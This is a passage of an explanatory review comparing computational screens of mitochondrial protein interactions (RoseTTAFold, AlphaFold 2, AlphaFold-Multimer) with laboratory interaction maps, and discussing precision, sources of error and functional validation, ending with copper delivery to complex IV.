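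The filter was nevertheless a big improvement on older methods. Pei and colleagues mixed each real pair with 100 random ones and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.01 for guessing. Direct coupling analysis (DCA), a statistical method that had worked well in bacteria, scored 0.014, while RoseTTAFold scored 0.113.

### Targeting peptides and false hubs

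RoseTTAFold repeatedly predicted false contacts between targeting peptides, and the team raised the area under the curve from 0.113 to 0.132 by ignoring them. This correction relies on UniProt's record of where each peptide ends, so it cannot help if the record is missing or wrong, which is perhaps most likely for the uncharacterized proteins that a screen is meant to study.

Thirteen proteins seemed to bind many others. To lower such proteins in the ranking, Pei and colleagues averaged each protein's 20 highest scores above 0.5, filling in 0.5 where there were fewer than 20. They then divided each pair's score by the higher of its two proteins' averages.

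Suppose two pairs both score 0.95. In the first pair, one protein has 20 partners that score 0.95, so its average is 0.95 and the pair's adjusted score is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. In the second, neither protein has any other partner above 0.5, so each protein's average is (0.95 + 19 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.52 and the adjusted score is about 1.8. The second pair ranks far higher because its proteins have fewer high-scoring partners.

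The penalty also lowers the scores of pairs involving proteins that really do have many partners. Earlier evidence supported most of the partners of ATP5PB, a subunit of the enzyme that makes ATP, but the formula treats it like the other 12. To limit this effect, the team combined the top 200 pairs by original score with the top 350 by adjusted score, which gave 401 distinct pairs.

### When a third protein is missing

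The false contact between MT-CO2 and MT-CO3, two subunits of complex IV, is harder to correct because it comes from modeling proteins in pairs. RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 both placed membrane-spanning segments of the two proteins against each other. In the real enzyme, MT-CO1 sits between them. Leaving it out exposes the surfaces that normally bind it, and the programs probably fitted these surfaces together. The error disappeared when the team added MT-CO1.

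Agreement between the two programs did not prevent this mistake. A database check might also have missed it, because MT-CO2 and MT-CO3 belong to the same enzyme.

It is unclear how common such errors are. Of the 401 candidates, 116 had a known structure or a close relative with one, and RoseTTAFold's predicted contacts clearly disagreed with the structure for only two. However, RoseTTAFold was trained on known structures, so it may do worse on pairs without one.

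Modeling every group of three proteins is impractical, since 1,118 proteins form about 232 million such groups. A lab can instead start from the pairwise results. For example, if three proteins in MitoMatch all appear to bind one another, modeling them together would take little computing time and would provide a check before an experiment.

Pairwise models can also suggest whether two proteins compete for a shared partner, since proteins whose binding sites overlap probably cannot bind at the same time. Pei and colleagues predicted that PYURF and NDUFAF8 bind NDUFAF5 at sites far apart, so NDUFAF5 could bind both at once.

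### What the 2021 screen found

PYURF's predicted contact with NDUFAF5 was one of the screen's best results. AlphaFold 2 gave it a probability of 0.998, and the preprint proposed a role in assembling complex I. Rensvold and colleagues published their experiments on the same pair the following year. The screen rejected another NDUFAF5 partner, NDUFAF8, although an earlier laboratory study had found that the two proteins bind. RoseTTAFold scored that pair at 0.911, but AlphaFold 2 gave it only 0.444, below the screen's cut-off of 0.5.

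The screen also paired COA8 with COX10, with a score above 0.99 in both programs. Biologists knew that cells need COA8 to assemble complex IV, but not what COA8 does. COX10 carries out a step in making a heme that complex IV needs, so COA8 might be part of the same enzyme. One disease-causing mutation in COA8 lies in the predicted interface, close to a COX10 residue that is also mutated in some patients. This is suggestive, but most known harmful mutations in COX10 are elsewhere.

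LYRM1, whose function was unknown, scored 0.902 with MTRF1L, a protein that helps mitochondria finish making a protein chain. The evidence for this pair was weaker, and LYRM1's proposed role in protein synthesis was inferred mostly from what MTRF1L does.

For some known interactions, the models added structural detail that could be checked against experimental results. COQ7 and COQ9 both help make coenzyme Q. Earlier experiments had found mutations in COQ9 that stop it from binding COQ7 without making COQ9 unstable. The mutated residues lie in the interface that AlphaFold 2 predicted, which is good evidence that it fitted the two proteins together correctly.

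### From mitochondria to nearly all human proteins

Pei and Cong later joined Zhang in a screen of almost the whole human proteome. The group's methods for finding coevolution had worked well in bacteria and yeast but were much less accurate for human proteins, partly because too few animal sequences were available. Only 20% of the 36,840 eukaryotic genomes in a major US public database came with a list of their proteins.

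The team extracted protein sequences from unannotated genomes and unassembled sequencing data. The resulting alignments drew on 21,414 species, compared with 3,082 eukaryotic species in a standard protein database, and were about seven times as deep as before.

The team also needed more examples of interfaces to train RoseTTAFold2-PPI. After removing complexes similar to human ones, the team had only 13,231 distinct groups from the Protein Data Bank. Many proteins consist of several domains, which fold separately and then pack against each other much as two proteins do, so the team added 223,441 groups of domain interfaces from AlphaFold's predicted structures of single proteins. The finished program was about 20 times as fast as AlphaFold 2.

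Even so, the team could not run it on every pair. This table shows how many pairs remained after each stage of the search.

| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| All pairs of 19,528 proteins | 191 million |
| Same compartment, or a protein of unknown location | 111 million |
| DCA | 43.6 million |
| RoseTTAFold2-PPI score above 0.3 | 1.9 million |
| AlphaFold 2, at 90% expected precision | 4,379 |

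DCA had done very badly on mitochondrial pairs, but it was useful here as a loose first filter. It removed about 60% of the pairs but kept more than 80% of those that the slower programs would have scored highly. For the last stage, the team chose AlphaFold 2, which had separated real pairs from random ones better than AlphaFold-Multimer in the team's benchmark.

The headline figure of 17,849 interactions combines the results of a blind search, which found 4,379, and two searches guided by earlier evidence. One guided search covered 5.23 million pairs with genetic associations and produced 7,201 interactions. The other covered 1.15 million pairs with some evidence of physical contact and produced 14,129. The results overlap, but at least 13,470 interactions, about three quarters of the total, came only from the guided searches. The Texas A&M screen is more like the blind search.

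Zhang's estimated recall of 8–22% follows from the expected precision. If 90% of the predictions are right, the map contains about 16,064 real interactions, which is 8% of the high estimate of how many exist (200,000) and 22% of the low one (74,000). The range therefore reflects uncertainty about the number of human interactions more than uncertainty about the predictions.

The map seems strong on membrane proteins, which are difficult to study in the laboratory. Of the 2,700 predictions with the least earlier evidence, 1,556 involve a protein that spans a membrane. The team worried that its programs might simply press water-repelling segments together, as happened with MT-CO2 and MT-CO3. In a test on membrane proteins, however, the screen found a larger share of their known interactions at high precision. This helps a mitochondrial map because many of the proteins are in the inner membrane.

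The map is worse at detecting interactions that involve short, flexible binding segments. The team removed most poorly conserved flexible regions because they tend to produce false hits, but this also lost some real interactions. Lambourne and colleagues checked the map against known structures and found that it recovered interactions between a domain and a short segment less than half as often as those between two domains.

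### Complexes in the AlphaFold Database

The AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted structures, used to cover only single proteins. Its first large release of complexes came on March 16, according to EMBL-EBI's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (2026). *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, by Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, describes the underlying AlphaFold-Multimer predictions for about 31 million protein pairs from 4,777 species and strains.

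Most of these, 23.4 million, pair a protein with a copy of itself. About 1.75 million passed the cut-offs and are now in the database. The cut-offs were an ipSAE of at least 0.6 in both directions, an average pLDDT of at least 70, and no more than 10 clashes between the chains' backbones.

Han and colleagues tested the ipSAE cut-off on 1,968 proteins known to form such pairs and 2,211 that experimenters had found as single chains. Precision was 86% and recall 66%, which implies that about 210 of the single-chain proteins passed the cut-off, a false positive rate of nearly 10%. Precision was this high only because the test included almost as many proteins that form pairs as single-chain proteins.

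The results for pairs of different proteins are less mature. The team took 7.6 million candidate pairs from STRING, a database of protein associations, without requiring strong evidence. Only about 57,000, or 0.75%, passed the same criteria. The false positive rate for these pairs must therefore be far below 10%, but the program may have missed many real interactions. To save time, the team had joined the two proteins' alignments without matching the rows by species, so the program could not detect coevolution between the chains.

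The 57,000 predictions are also a skewed sample. Pairs were more likely to pass if the two proteins had similar sequences and lengths, and so resembled a protein paired with a copy of itself. Han and colleagues called these predictions "tentatively" high-confidence and held them back for further calibration.

For now, the database mainly complements a screen like the Texas A&M one by showing which proteins might bind their own copies. Such binding can also affect a protein's shape. A slime mold protein called Eaf had an average pLDDT of 51 when AlphaFold modeled one chain and 86 when it modeled two, because each chain supplies a piece that completes the other's fold. A screen that includes only one copy of such a protein could get its shape wrong and then miss its other partners.

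### An older approach

Before programs could predict complexes directly from sequences, researchers relied on docking. In *MEGADOCK-Web-Mito*, Ohue, Watanabe and Akiyama (2021) used rigid docking to build a database of predicted interactions among 654 human mitochondrial proteins. Rigid docking treats the two structures as solid objects, so it does poorly if a protein changes shape when it binds. It needs no alignments, but it requires a known structure for each protein.

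Many of the 654 proteins had several known structures, so the team docked 1,675 structures against one another, for 2,805,625 combinations. Each combination took about 10 seconds on one node of a supercomputer, and the whole job took 4.3 days on many nodes. The 654 proteins form 213,531 distinct pairs, about a third as many as in the Texas A&M screen.

Users choose their own cut-off, and Ohue and colleagues did not report a total number of hits or a precision. Their example for PCCA, an enzyme in the mitochondrial matrix, is not very convincing, because its high-scoring partners include p53, which is best known for its role in the nucleus, and the cytoplasmic version of another enzyme.

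### The maps side by side

The table below also includes the about 40,000 pairs of genome-maintenance proteins that Schmid and Walter modeled for Predictomes. A blank means no figure is available.

| Map | Pairs | Method | Hits | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohue and colleagues | 2,805,625 (structures) | Rigid docking | | |
| Pei and colleagues | 605,099 | RoseTTAFold, then AlphaFold 2 | 136 | At least 87% |
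| Zhang | 191 million | DCA, RoseTTAFold2-PPI, AlphaFold 2, plus earlier evidence | 17,849 | 90% (expected) |
| Schmid and Walter | About 40,000 | AlphaFold-Multimer and SPOC | | |
| Han and colleagues, identical proteins | 23.4 million | AlphaFold-Multimer | 1.75 million | 86% (in a balanced test) |
| Han and colleagues, different proteins | 7.6 million | AlphaFold-Multimer | About 57,000 | |
| Texas A&M | 630,003 | AlphaFold-Multimer | 2,895 | |

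The two mitochondrial screens that started from sequences tested nearly the same number of pairs, but the Texas A&M team reported 21 times as many hits. Dropping the RoseTTAFold filter could explain part of the difference. If AlphaFold 2 alone had found 400 of the known interactions at 87% precision, it would have produced about 460 hits. The Texas A&M total is still six times that. AlphaFold-Multimer may recognize many interactions that the single-chain program misses, since DeepMind trained it on complexes. The newer screen may also have used a looser cut-off and accepted more false pairs. Without a stated precision, readers cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

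### What counts as "never reported"

Whether a predicted pair counts as new depends on which sources the team searched. Zhang counted 3,631 of the 17,849 predictions (20%) as absent from UniProt, BioGRID and STRING. But when the team searched the literature, it found that researchers had already tested some of these pairs and the results had not reached the databases.

Lambourne and colleagues show how much the definition matters. They took the 15,799 predictions from Zhang's map that met their stricter cut-offs and removed those with earlier evidence, one kind of evidence at a time.

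| Evidence removed so far | Predictions left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known structures of the same pair | 13,419 | 85% |
| Also structures of related pairs | 7,738 | 49% |
| Also high-quality maps of direct binding | 6,236 | 39% |
| Also records of proteins in the same complex | 2,869 | 18% |

A university could accurately announce that most of the interactions were new or that most were already known, depending on which row it used. The last step is the most debatable, because a prediction that two proteins touch adds information if biologists knew only that they share a complex, even though the pair itself is not new.

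Previously reported interactions are not necessarily real. Zhang estimated each database's precision by dividing the share of its pairs that the screen found by the screen's overall recall. If the screen finds 15% of real interactions but only 3% of a database's pairs, about a fifth of the database's pairs are probably real. By this method, the full BioGRID and STRING collections of physical interactions had a precision of only 6–23%. The method assumes that the screen is equally good at finding every kind of interaction. But the screen often misses short binding segments, so the method may underrate databases that contain many of them.

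These differences make the Texas A&M figure hard to interpret. More than half of its 2,895 interactions were new, so at most 1,447 had earlier reports. In 2021, Pei and colleagues counted 1,563 mitochondrial pairs with strong support. If close to 1,447 of the Texas A&M pairs met that standard, the screen would have found over 90% of the well-supported interactions, whereas AlphaFold 2 found 25% of the pairs with at least three BioGRID studies. The list of well-supported pairs has probably grown since 2021, but it seems more likely that the team also counted pairs with weaker evidence as previously reported.

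## Laboratory maps of mitochondrial protein interactions

Much of the evidence behind "previously reported" interactions comes from laboratory experiments on hundreds of proteins at once. For mitochondria, researchers mainly use affinity purification, proximity labeling, cross-linking and complexome profiling. All four use mass spectrometry to identify proteins, but they detect different relations, and none proves direct binding on its own.

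### Affinity purification

In affinity purification, researchers choose one protein as bait and pull it out of a cell extract along with whatever is attached to it. They tag the bait, or use an antibody that recognizes it, and break open the cells or purified mitochondria with a mild detergent. The bait sticks to a solid material, and the researchers wash away everything that isn't attached and identify what remains.

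Hundreds to thousands of unrelated proteins also remain, according to Sharma, Chakroborty and colleagues (2026) in *Mass spectrometry proteomics for studying mitostasis*. To find the real partners, researchers repeat the experiment with an untagged bait as a control and look for proteins that are much more abundant when the bait has its tag. If a real partner doesn't show up in the control at all, researchers have to assume a low value for it there to calculate the ratio between the two abundances.

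Breaking open the mitochondria can lead to both missed and false interactions, because weakly bound partners may fall off and proteins from different compartments may come into contact. A protein that remains after washing also may not touch the bait, since a third protein can connect the two.

The largest recent map for mitochondria comes from baker's yeast. Jessulat, Phanse and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in May 2026 as *Global mitochondrial connectivity map reveals the landscape of yeast functional assemblies*. They tagged 740 mitochondrial proteins and used each as bait, and they also separated mitochondrial extracts into fractions to see which proteins stayed together. Combining the two kinds of data gave 13,716 associations and 556 complexes made of different proteins, many of them previously unknown.

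That is nearly five times the 2,895 interactions in the Texas A&M catalogue, although yeast has fewer mitochondrial proteins than humans. But the two totals are counts of different things. For example, MitoCarta3.0 lists 44 subunits of human complex I, which make 946 possible pairs. A map of associations could include all 946, while a map of direct binding should include only the pairs that touch, and most subunits touch only a few others.

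The yeast team also predicted 852,146 interactions across 271 genomes, or about 3,100 per genome, and tested some of them in human cell lines and mouse brain. A match between one of the untested predictions and a pair in the Texas A&M catalogue would not be laboratory confirmation, because both are predictions.

### Proximity labeling

Proximity labeling takes place in living cells. Researchers fuse an enzyme to the bait, and the enzyme attaches biotin, a small molecule, to nearby proteins. The researchers then break open the cells and collect the proteins that carry biotin.

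The biotin stays attached even if the proteins later separate, so the method can detect weak and brief interactions that affinity purification misses. Researchers can also use harsh detergents, which helps with membrane proteins. BioID, one of the most common enzymes, labels lysine residues within about 10 nanometers. The original version takes about 18 hours to label proteins, while a newer one, TurboID, takes about 10 minutes. APEX2 takes a minute or less and mostly labels tyrosines. Estimates of its usual reach range from 10 to 20 nanometers, and some of its labels land farther away.

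The main earlier reference for human mitochondria is a BioID map that Antonicka, Lin and colleagues published in 2020 as *A High-Density Human Mitochondrial Proximity Interaction Network*. They used 100 baits from all the mitochondrial compartments and found 15,626 proximity interactions involving 1,465 proteins. Only 528 of these had previously been annotated as mitochondrial. Some of the others are probably nearby proteins outside the mitochondria, because baits on the outer membrane labeled proteins in the cytosol and on other organelles.

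The map has an average of about 156 interactions per bait, compared with about five predicted partners per protein in the Texas A&M catalogue. A typical protein is very unlikely to bind 156 others directly. A sphere with a radius of 10 nanometers has 64 times the volume of a protein 5 nanometers across. Even if half the sphere is water, about 30 such proteins could fit inside at once, and many more could pass through in 18 hours.

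Labeling also does not always distinguish proteins in different membranes. Kang and colleagues found ambiguous labeling on some small inner membrane proteins, which can be within reach of an enzyme anchored to the outer membrane. A good control is to fuse the same enzyme to an unrelated protein in the same compartment. If both fusions label a protein equally, that protein is probably just abundant there.

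The enzyme can also change where the bait goes. In earlier experiments, COX14 appeared to be in the outer membrane. Kang and colleagues concluded that it belongs in the inner membrane, and that the attached enzyme had probably stopped it from getting there. Even if an experiment correctly identifies a misplaced bait's neighbors, they may be irrelevant to what the protein normally does.

Proximity data can still help researchers study protein function. Antonicka and colleagues looked for proteins that the same baits tended to label, and used these patterns to assign uncharacterized proteins to functional groups. A protein's group can suggest what it does, such as helping to make other proteins, but doesn't identify which protein it binds.

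### Cross-linking

Cross-linking gives more precise information about distance. A cross-linker is a small molecule with two reactive ends joined by a spacer. Researchers usually add it to intact mitochondria isolated from cells. Each end attaches to a nearby residue, often a lysine. The researchers then cut the proteins into short pieces and look for pairs that are still joined. If the two pieces come from different proteins, those proteins were close together, and the link shows roughly which parts of them were near each other.

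In *Higher-Order Structural Organization of the Mitochondrial Proteome Charted by In Situ Cross-Linking*, Hevler and Heck (2023) report that cross-linking has a resolution of less than 3 nanometers, which makes it a good check on AlphaFold-Multimer. If a predicted structure puts two linked residues 8 nanometers apart, either the structure is wrong or the link formed in a different arrangement of the proteins.

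MRPS36 is short for "mitochondrial ribosomal protein S36", but a study suggested that the protein belongs to the 2-oxoglutarate dehydrogenase complex, a large metabolic enzyme. Cross-links from cow heart mitochondria later supported this, and researchers used them with AlphaFold-Multimer to model how the protein fits into the enzyme.

The biggest weakness of cross-linking is its low coverage. Most protein pieces never become linked, so the method favors abundant proteins. In one data set that Hevler and Heck describe, only 376 of 4,127 identified proteins had any cross-links, including links within a single protein. The median abundance of these 376 was about 80 times that of all the identified proteins. Contaminants may account for part of the gap, because far fewer than 4,127 mitochondrial proteins are known.

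The method found more than 1,000 pairs of linked proteins, but the pairs with at least five different links all involved the abundant machinery that produces energy. Two of these pairs connect parts of the enzyme that makes ATP to citrate synthase, a common enzyme in the matrix. These could be functional interactions, or the proteins could be so abundant that they often bump into each other.

Researchers usually check cross-links against known structures. Hevler and Heck warn that this can greatly underestimate the number of false positives in a study of a whole organelle. A false link between two random proteins usually has no known structure to contradict it, so the check misses it.

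### Complexome profiling

Complexome profiling works without a bait or a tag. Researchers dissolve the mitochondrial membranes with a mild detergent and use an electric field to pull the intact complexes through a gel, which separates them mainly by size. They then cut the gel into slices and measure the amount of each protein in each slice. Proteins from the same complex should peak in the same slices.

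*Mitochondrial complexome reveals quality-control pathways of protein import* describes MitCOM, a 2023 yeast data set that was the most detailed early map of this kind. The team cut the gel into 245 slices, each 0.3 millimeters wide, and measured 906 mitochondrial proteins. It found 5,224 peaks in the 818 proteins whose peaks it could analyze, or about six per protein. Only about 1% of the proteins had a single peak. Most mitochondrial proteins therefore seem to belong to several assemblies, and a list of binding partners does not show which partners are present together.

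The 245 slices contain 5,224 peaks, an average of about 21 per slice, so many proteins will peak together by coincidence, even in such a finely cut gel. The team compared the shapes and heights of the peaks to narrow down the candidates, but still considered affinity purification and functional tests necessary to assign a protein to a complex. The map also starts at about 80 kilodaltons, roughly the mass of 730 residues, so it could miss a complex of two small proteins.

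Some complexes also fall apart during the procedure. Sharma and colleagues give the example of TOMM70, which helps receive proteins at the outer membrane. It separates from the rest of the TOM complex, so complexome profiling misses their well-known association.

Rigoni, Calvo and colleagues (2025), in *MARIGOLD and MitoCIAO, two searchable compendia to visualize and functionalize protein complexes*, used the method to study how complexes change. They compared untreated mouse heart mitochondria with two treated samples. Both treatments made the outer membrane leaky, as happens during programmed cell death, but only one also reshaped the cristae. The resulting database, MARIGOLD, shows where 627 proteins appeared in the gel under each condition.

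MitoCIAO uses these data to calculate how closely the distributions of two proteins match. As a test, the team looked up a core protein of MICOS, a complex that shapes the cristae, and MitoCIAO returned most of its known partners. A similar search for OPA1, which also shapes the cristae, returned 56 candidates under all three conditions and 42 more under two of them.

Most of these 98 proteins are unlikely to bind OPA1 directly. The team used only 25 slices, and at a 5% significance threshold, up to about 31 of the other 626 proteins could match by chance in a single condition. The team also pooled three experiments before the analysis, so users cannot see how much the results varied between them.

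Comparing conditions gives better evidence, because two proteins that move together after a treatment are more likely to be connected. ATAD3A appeared with OPA1 in a complex of about 500 kilodaltons, which became less abundant when the cristae changed shape. ATAD3A also appeared in a complex about twice as large, which did not become less abundant. Further work linked the larger complex to the stability of mitochondrial ribosomes, which suggests ATAD3A has two separate roles.

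A 2026 preprint, *Super-resolution complexome of human mitochondria elucidates translocase, morphology and OXPHOS networks*, maps human mitochondria in much more detail, with over 7,000 peaks. Its measurements are precise enough to distinguish the regular members of some complexes from proteins that attach to only some copies of a complex. AlphaFold-Multimer cannot make this distinction because its scores do not depend on how much of each protein a cell contains.

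The same kind of experiment can reveal effects that a structure predictor would probably miss. *A single-amino-acid cleavage controls global mitochondrial complex integrity* compared normal human cells with cells lacking ICP55, an enzyme that removes one amino acid from the start of certain proteins. Several large complexes were less stable in the cells without ICP55. AlphaFold-Multimer would probably predict almost the same structure with or without the extra amino acid.

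### Combining proximity labeling with AlphaFold-Multimer

MitoAtlas, which Kang and colleagues posted as a preprint in April 2026, combines laboratory and computer evidence. The team used 42 baits, four of them outside mitochondria, and identified the exact residues that the enzymes had labeled, 13,440 sites in all. These sites helped show which parts of a protein are on each side of a membrane. The atlas covers 861 mitochondrial proteins.

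The team selected proteins with labels specific to one bait and ran AlphaFold-Multimer on each protein-bait pair. This produced 47 proposed interactions, about one per bait. The labeling had already removed most of the possible pairs, which limited the number of false positives.

One of the baits was LETM1, a protein involved in moving calcium across the inner membrane. It specifically labeled three proteins, including citrate synthase and SLC25A3, the copper carrier that Gohil's lab studied. AlphaFold-Multimer modeled LETM1 with citrate synthase at a model confidence of 0.80. Changing LETM1 residues at the predicted interface stopped the two proteins from binding, but four disease mutations farther from it did not.

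Researchers disagree about whether LETM1 is in the matrix or embedded in the inner membrane. Kang and colleagues consider its interaction with citrate synthase further evidence that it is in the matrix. The labeling supports that view, but the interaction adds little, because an inner membrane protein with a part in the matrix could also bind citrate synthase.

The team also used its location data to check 29,257 mitochondrial interactions that other researchers had predicted. It found 77 pairs whose locations were incompatible, compared with 26 using MitoCarta3.0. The 77 pairs were 7.0% of those it could check, which implies that the team had detailed enough data for only about 1,100 pairs. The real error rate could be higher, because a false pair passes the check if both proteins are in the same compartment. But some of the 77 may be real interactions between proteins assigned to the wrong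 location.

The incompatible pairs had a median prediction score of 0.831, compared with 0.946 for the others. This suggests the scores help show which pairs are wrong. But 0.831 is still high, so a researcher who looked only at the score could easily accept many of the incompatible pairs.

### When agreement is informative

A predicted interaction becomes more credible if a laboratory map lists the same pair. The agreement is stronger evidence when the computed and laboratory maps rarely contain the same errors.

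Suppose that half of the pairs in a computed map really bind, and that a laboratory map lists 20% of the real ones, close to the 22% of well-documented yeast interactions that Lambourne and colleagues' main assay detected. The table shows how the precision of the predictions would change.

| Share of false predictions also in the laboratory map | Precision of pairs in both maps | Precision of pairs only in the computed map |
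|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 45% |
| 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 10% | 67% | 47% |

The first row is realistic only if the two maps make mostly unrelated mistakes, and some of their mistakes are unrelated. In affinity purification, proteins can stick to the solid material or to the tag, and AlphaFold-Multimer models neither. The false contacts between targeting peptides in Pei and colleagues' screen cannot appear in an experiment on finished proteins, which no longer have those peptides.

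The two methods' errors about location are also fairly independent, because AlphaFold-Multimer does not account for compartments, while proximity labeling detects proteins where they are in living cells. Finding two proteins close together by labeling largely rules out the possibility that they fit together but never meet.

Laboratory methods and computational predictions can share other mistakes. Affinity purification and complexome profiling would probably find MT-CO2 and MT-CO3 together because they are parts of the same enzyme, and Pei and colleagues' pairwise models wrongly put them in direct contact. In such a case, agreement is evidence that the proteins belong to the same complex, but not that they touch. A cross-link between residues that are close in the predicted structure would be better evidence of contact.

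The laboratory maps can also share data with computational predictions. Schmid and Walter's classifier SPOC uses earlier experiments from BioGRID, so its agreement with those experiments partly results from using them. Hevler and Heck describe AlphaLink, a version of AlphaFold that takes cross-links as input, so the same cross-links cannot independently test its predictions. The location check in MitoAtlas has a milder version of this problem, because one of the four tools used to find membrane-spanning segments relied on AlphaFold structures.

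Abundant, stable complexes are easier for both kinds of method to detect. They produce the most cross-links, and many have known structures that were available to train AlphaFold-Multimer. High agreement on these complexes is therefore weak evidence that the Texas A&M predictions are accurate for the 85 uncharacterized proteins.

Laboratory maps are not fully independent of one another either. The BioID map, MitoAtlas and the human complexome all come from HEK293 cells, a line derived from human kidney tissue, or from close variants of that line. Proteins that these cells do not make, which may include the macrophage protein IRG1, would be missing from all three.

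### Why a missing pair is weak evidence

In the last column of the table, precision falls only from 50% to between 45% and 47%. If a laboratory method finds just a fifth of the real interactions, a pair's absence from its map is not strong evidence that the two proteins don't interact.

Laboratory maps leave many protein pairs without a direct test. The BioID map, for example, used 100 baits, and it could directly observe an interaction only if at least one of the two proteins was a bait. Even if all 100 baits were among the roughly 1,123 proteins in the Texas A&M screen, they would cover about 107,000 of the 630,003 pairs, or 17%.

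Methods without baits have a similar problem if they do not detect both proteins. For *CHCHD2 mutant mice link mitochondrial deficits to PD pathophysiology*, researchers separated mitochondrial extracts from mouse brains by size and identified 297 of the 1,140 proteins on the mouse list. This 26% of the proteins forms only about 7% of the possible pairs.

A method can detect two proteins but miss the interaction between them. The proteins may bind too weakly to stay together in the detergent, or they may bind only in another tissue or under stress. They may also have no suitable residues for a cross-linker to join, or the tag may block the surface where they bind.

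A missing pair is more informative when the experiment had a good chance of finding it. If a working bait captures its known partners but repeatedly fails to capture an abundant protein predicted to bind it tightly, the prediction is probably wrong, at least for those cells and conditions. If two yeast proteins have clear peaks in MitCOM but never in the same part of the gel, they probably do not form a stable complex in the conditions tested, though they could still bind briefly.

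## From a predicted partner to a tested function

When a laboratory map supports a predicted pair, biologists still have to find out what the binding does. Five kinds of evidence can connect a pair to a function: the proteins are in the same compartment, they bind, mutations at the predicted interface stop the binding, cells that lack either protein have a similar defect, and adding back the normal gene repairs that defect.

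### The five tests

In *Mitochondrial Protein Interaction Mapping Identifies Regulators of Respiratory Chain Function*, Floyd, Wilkerson and colleagues (2016) gathered most of this evidence for NDUFAF8, which binds PYURF's partner NDUFAF5. They had chosen 50 of the at least 228 mitochondrial proteins they considered uncharacterized. The 50 included NDUFAF8, which then had only a placeholder name, C17orf89.

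Checking where each protein is located rules out pairs that fit together but are never in the same compartment. Floyd and colleagues used a microscope to confirm that their tagged proteins reached the mitochondria. For a membrane protein, researchers also need to know which side of the membrane the predicted interface is on.

Showing that the proteins bind rules out a purely computational error. When the team pulled NDUFAF8 out of cell extracts, 1,415 other proteins came with it, but only four mitochondrial ones passed its cut-off in both cell lines, and NDUFAF5 scored highest. To rule out a third protein linking the two, researchers need to test them in purified form. The same team did this for another pair, LYRM5 and the electron transfer flavoprotein (ETF), which stayed together in a column that separates proteins by size.

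Mutating the interface tests whether the proteins bind where the program predicted. The mutated protein must still fold and do its other jobs, or the loss of binding could be a side effect of broader damage. The human enzyme AK2 provides a nearly ideal comparison because it has two natural versions. Rothemann, Pavlenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction with AK2A links AIFM1 to cellular energy metabolism* that AK2A and AK2B have similar enzyme activity but differ at one end of the chain. Only AK2A binds AIFM1, another enzyme in the intermembrane space, and its last seven residues are responsible.

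Removing each protein shows whether the binding matters to the cell. When Floyd and colleagues reduced the amount of NDUFAF8 in human cells, complex I activity fell sharply. They also reduced four other proteins involved in complex I, one at a time, and the pattern of lost subunits was most similar for NDUFAF8 and NDUFAF5. Cells short of NDUFAF8 also lost most of their NDUFAF5, which links the two more directly, since proteins can cause similar defects without working together.

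Adding the normal gene back rules out damage from the method, such as accidentally silencing a second gene. NDUFAF8 restored much of the missing complex I activity, while an unrelated fluorescent protein did not.

This rescue experiment is most informative when researchers also test a gene with the interface mutation. If the cell makes similar amounts of the normal and mutated proteins but only the normal one repairs it, the function probably depends on the binding. Rothemann and colleagues used this approach, putting AK2A or AK2B into cells that had neither. AK2A supported growth on a fuel that makes cells rely on respiration, and they concluded that its binding to AIFM1 is important under those conditions.

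### Why yeast is useful

Baker's yeast makes many of these experiments easier, and Gohil's team used it alongside human cells to confirm several of the team's predictions. Yeast can live without respiration by fermenting sugar (Caron-Godon, Collington and colleagues, 2024, *More than Just Bread and Wine*). Researchers can therefore keep a strain with a broken respiratory gene alive on glucose, then move it to a fuel it cannot ferment. If the strain stops growing, the gene is probably necessary for respiration.

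Yeast can also live with either one or two copies of each chromosome, so if a patient inherited a different variant of a gene from each parent, researchers can test the variants separately and together.

Many human genes work in yeast. Caron-Godon and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to replace essential yeast genes with their single human counterparts and succeeded for 47% of them. Researchers identified human COX10 by putting a collection of human genes into yeast with a defective COX10 and looking for one that restored its function.

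A human protein that fails to replace its yeast counterpart may still have the same function. Human COA6 worked in yeast only after researchers attached the front part of the yeast version. Baker's yeast also has no complex I, so it is of little use for testing NDUFAF8, and it seems to lack COA8, COX10's predicted partner.

### How copper reaches complex IV

Copper delivery to complex IV (cytochrome c oxidase) illustrates what a list of partners leaves out. Gohil's team first tried AlphaFold-Multimer on this pathway, but the account below comes from independent reviews and earlier experiments.

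Complex IV passes electrons to oxygen. It has 14 subunits, and cells need about 30 other proteins to build it. *Mammalian copper homeostasis* (Lutsenko, Roy and Tsvetkov, 2024) describes the enzyme's two copper sites. The CuA site, in the subunit MT-CO2, contains two copper atoms and receives electrons from a small carrier protein, cytochrome c. The electrons then move to the CuB site in MT-CO1, where one copper atom and a heme, a molecule that contains iron, bind oxygen.

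Loose copper can displace other metals from proteins and damage enzymes, so cells use a series of proteins to carry it. Mitochondria store copper in the matrix, attached to a small non-protein molecule. The copper then has to cross the inner membrane to reach the intermembrane space. SLC25A3 is involved in this transport, and Gohil's separate study of heart cells supports movement out of the matrix. But *Copper, cuproptosis, and cancer* notes that earlier experiments supported movement into the matrix, and recommends stating the experimental model behind any claim about direction.

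In the intermembrane space, COX17 picks up the copper and delivers it to three proteins anchored in the inner membrane. Two of them, SCO1 and SCO2, supply the CuA site. According to Caron-Godon and colleagues, the human versions form a complex with MT-CO2 and each supply it with one copper ion. The third protein, COX11, supplies the CuB site.

COA6 helps SCO1 and SCO2 bind copper but does not carry copper to the enzyme itself. SCO1 and SCO2 each hold copper with a pair of cysteines, which cannot pick up copper when they are bonded to each other. COA6 breaks that bond so the protein can bind copper again.

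A structure of COX17 bound to SCO1 would not show which protein gives copper to the other. Much of the evidence for the direction came from yeast genetics. Extra SCO1 restored respiration in yeast without COX17, but extra COX17 did not help yeast without SCO1. The likely explanation is that SCO1 acts later. When SCO1 is plentiful, some of it can obtain copper without COX17, but COX17 cannot finish the delivery alone.

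Another yeast experiment suggested that SCO1 delivers copper only to CuA. Researchers copied a mutation from a patient's SCO2 into yeast SCO1, which does the equivalent job. The yeast had almost normal amounts of the subunit that contains CuB but no detectable amount of the one that contains CuA. Later experiments supported this conclusion.

### Why brief handovers are hard to catch

The copper carrier COX17 must detach from SCO1 before it can collect more copper, so evolution probably favors weak binding at this step. Weak binding is hard to detect in the laboratory, especially after researchers break open cells and dilute their contents.

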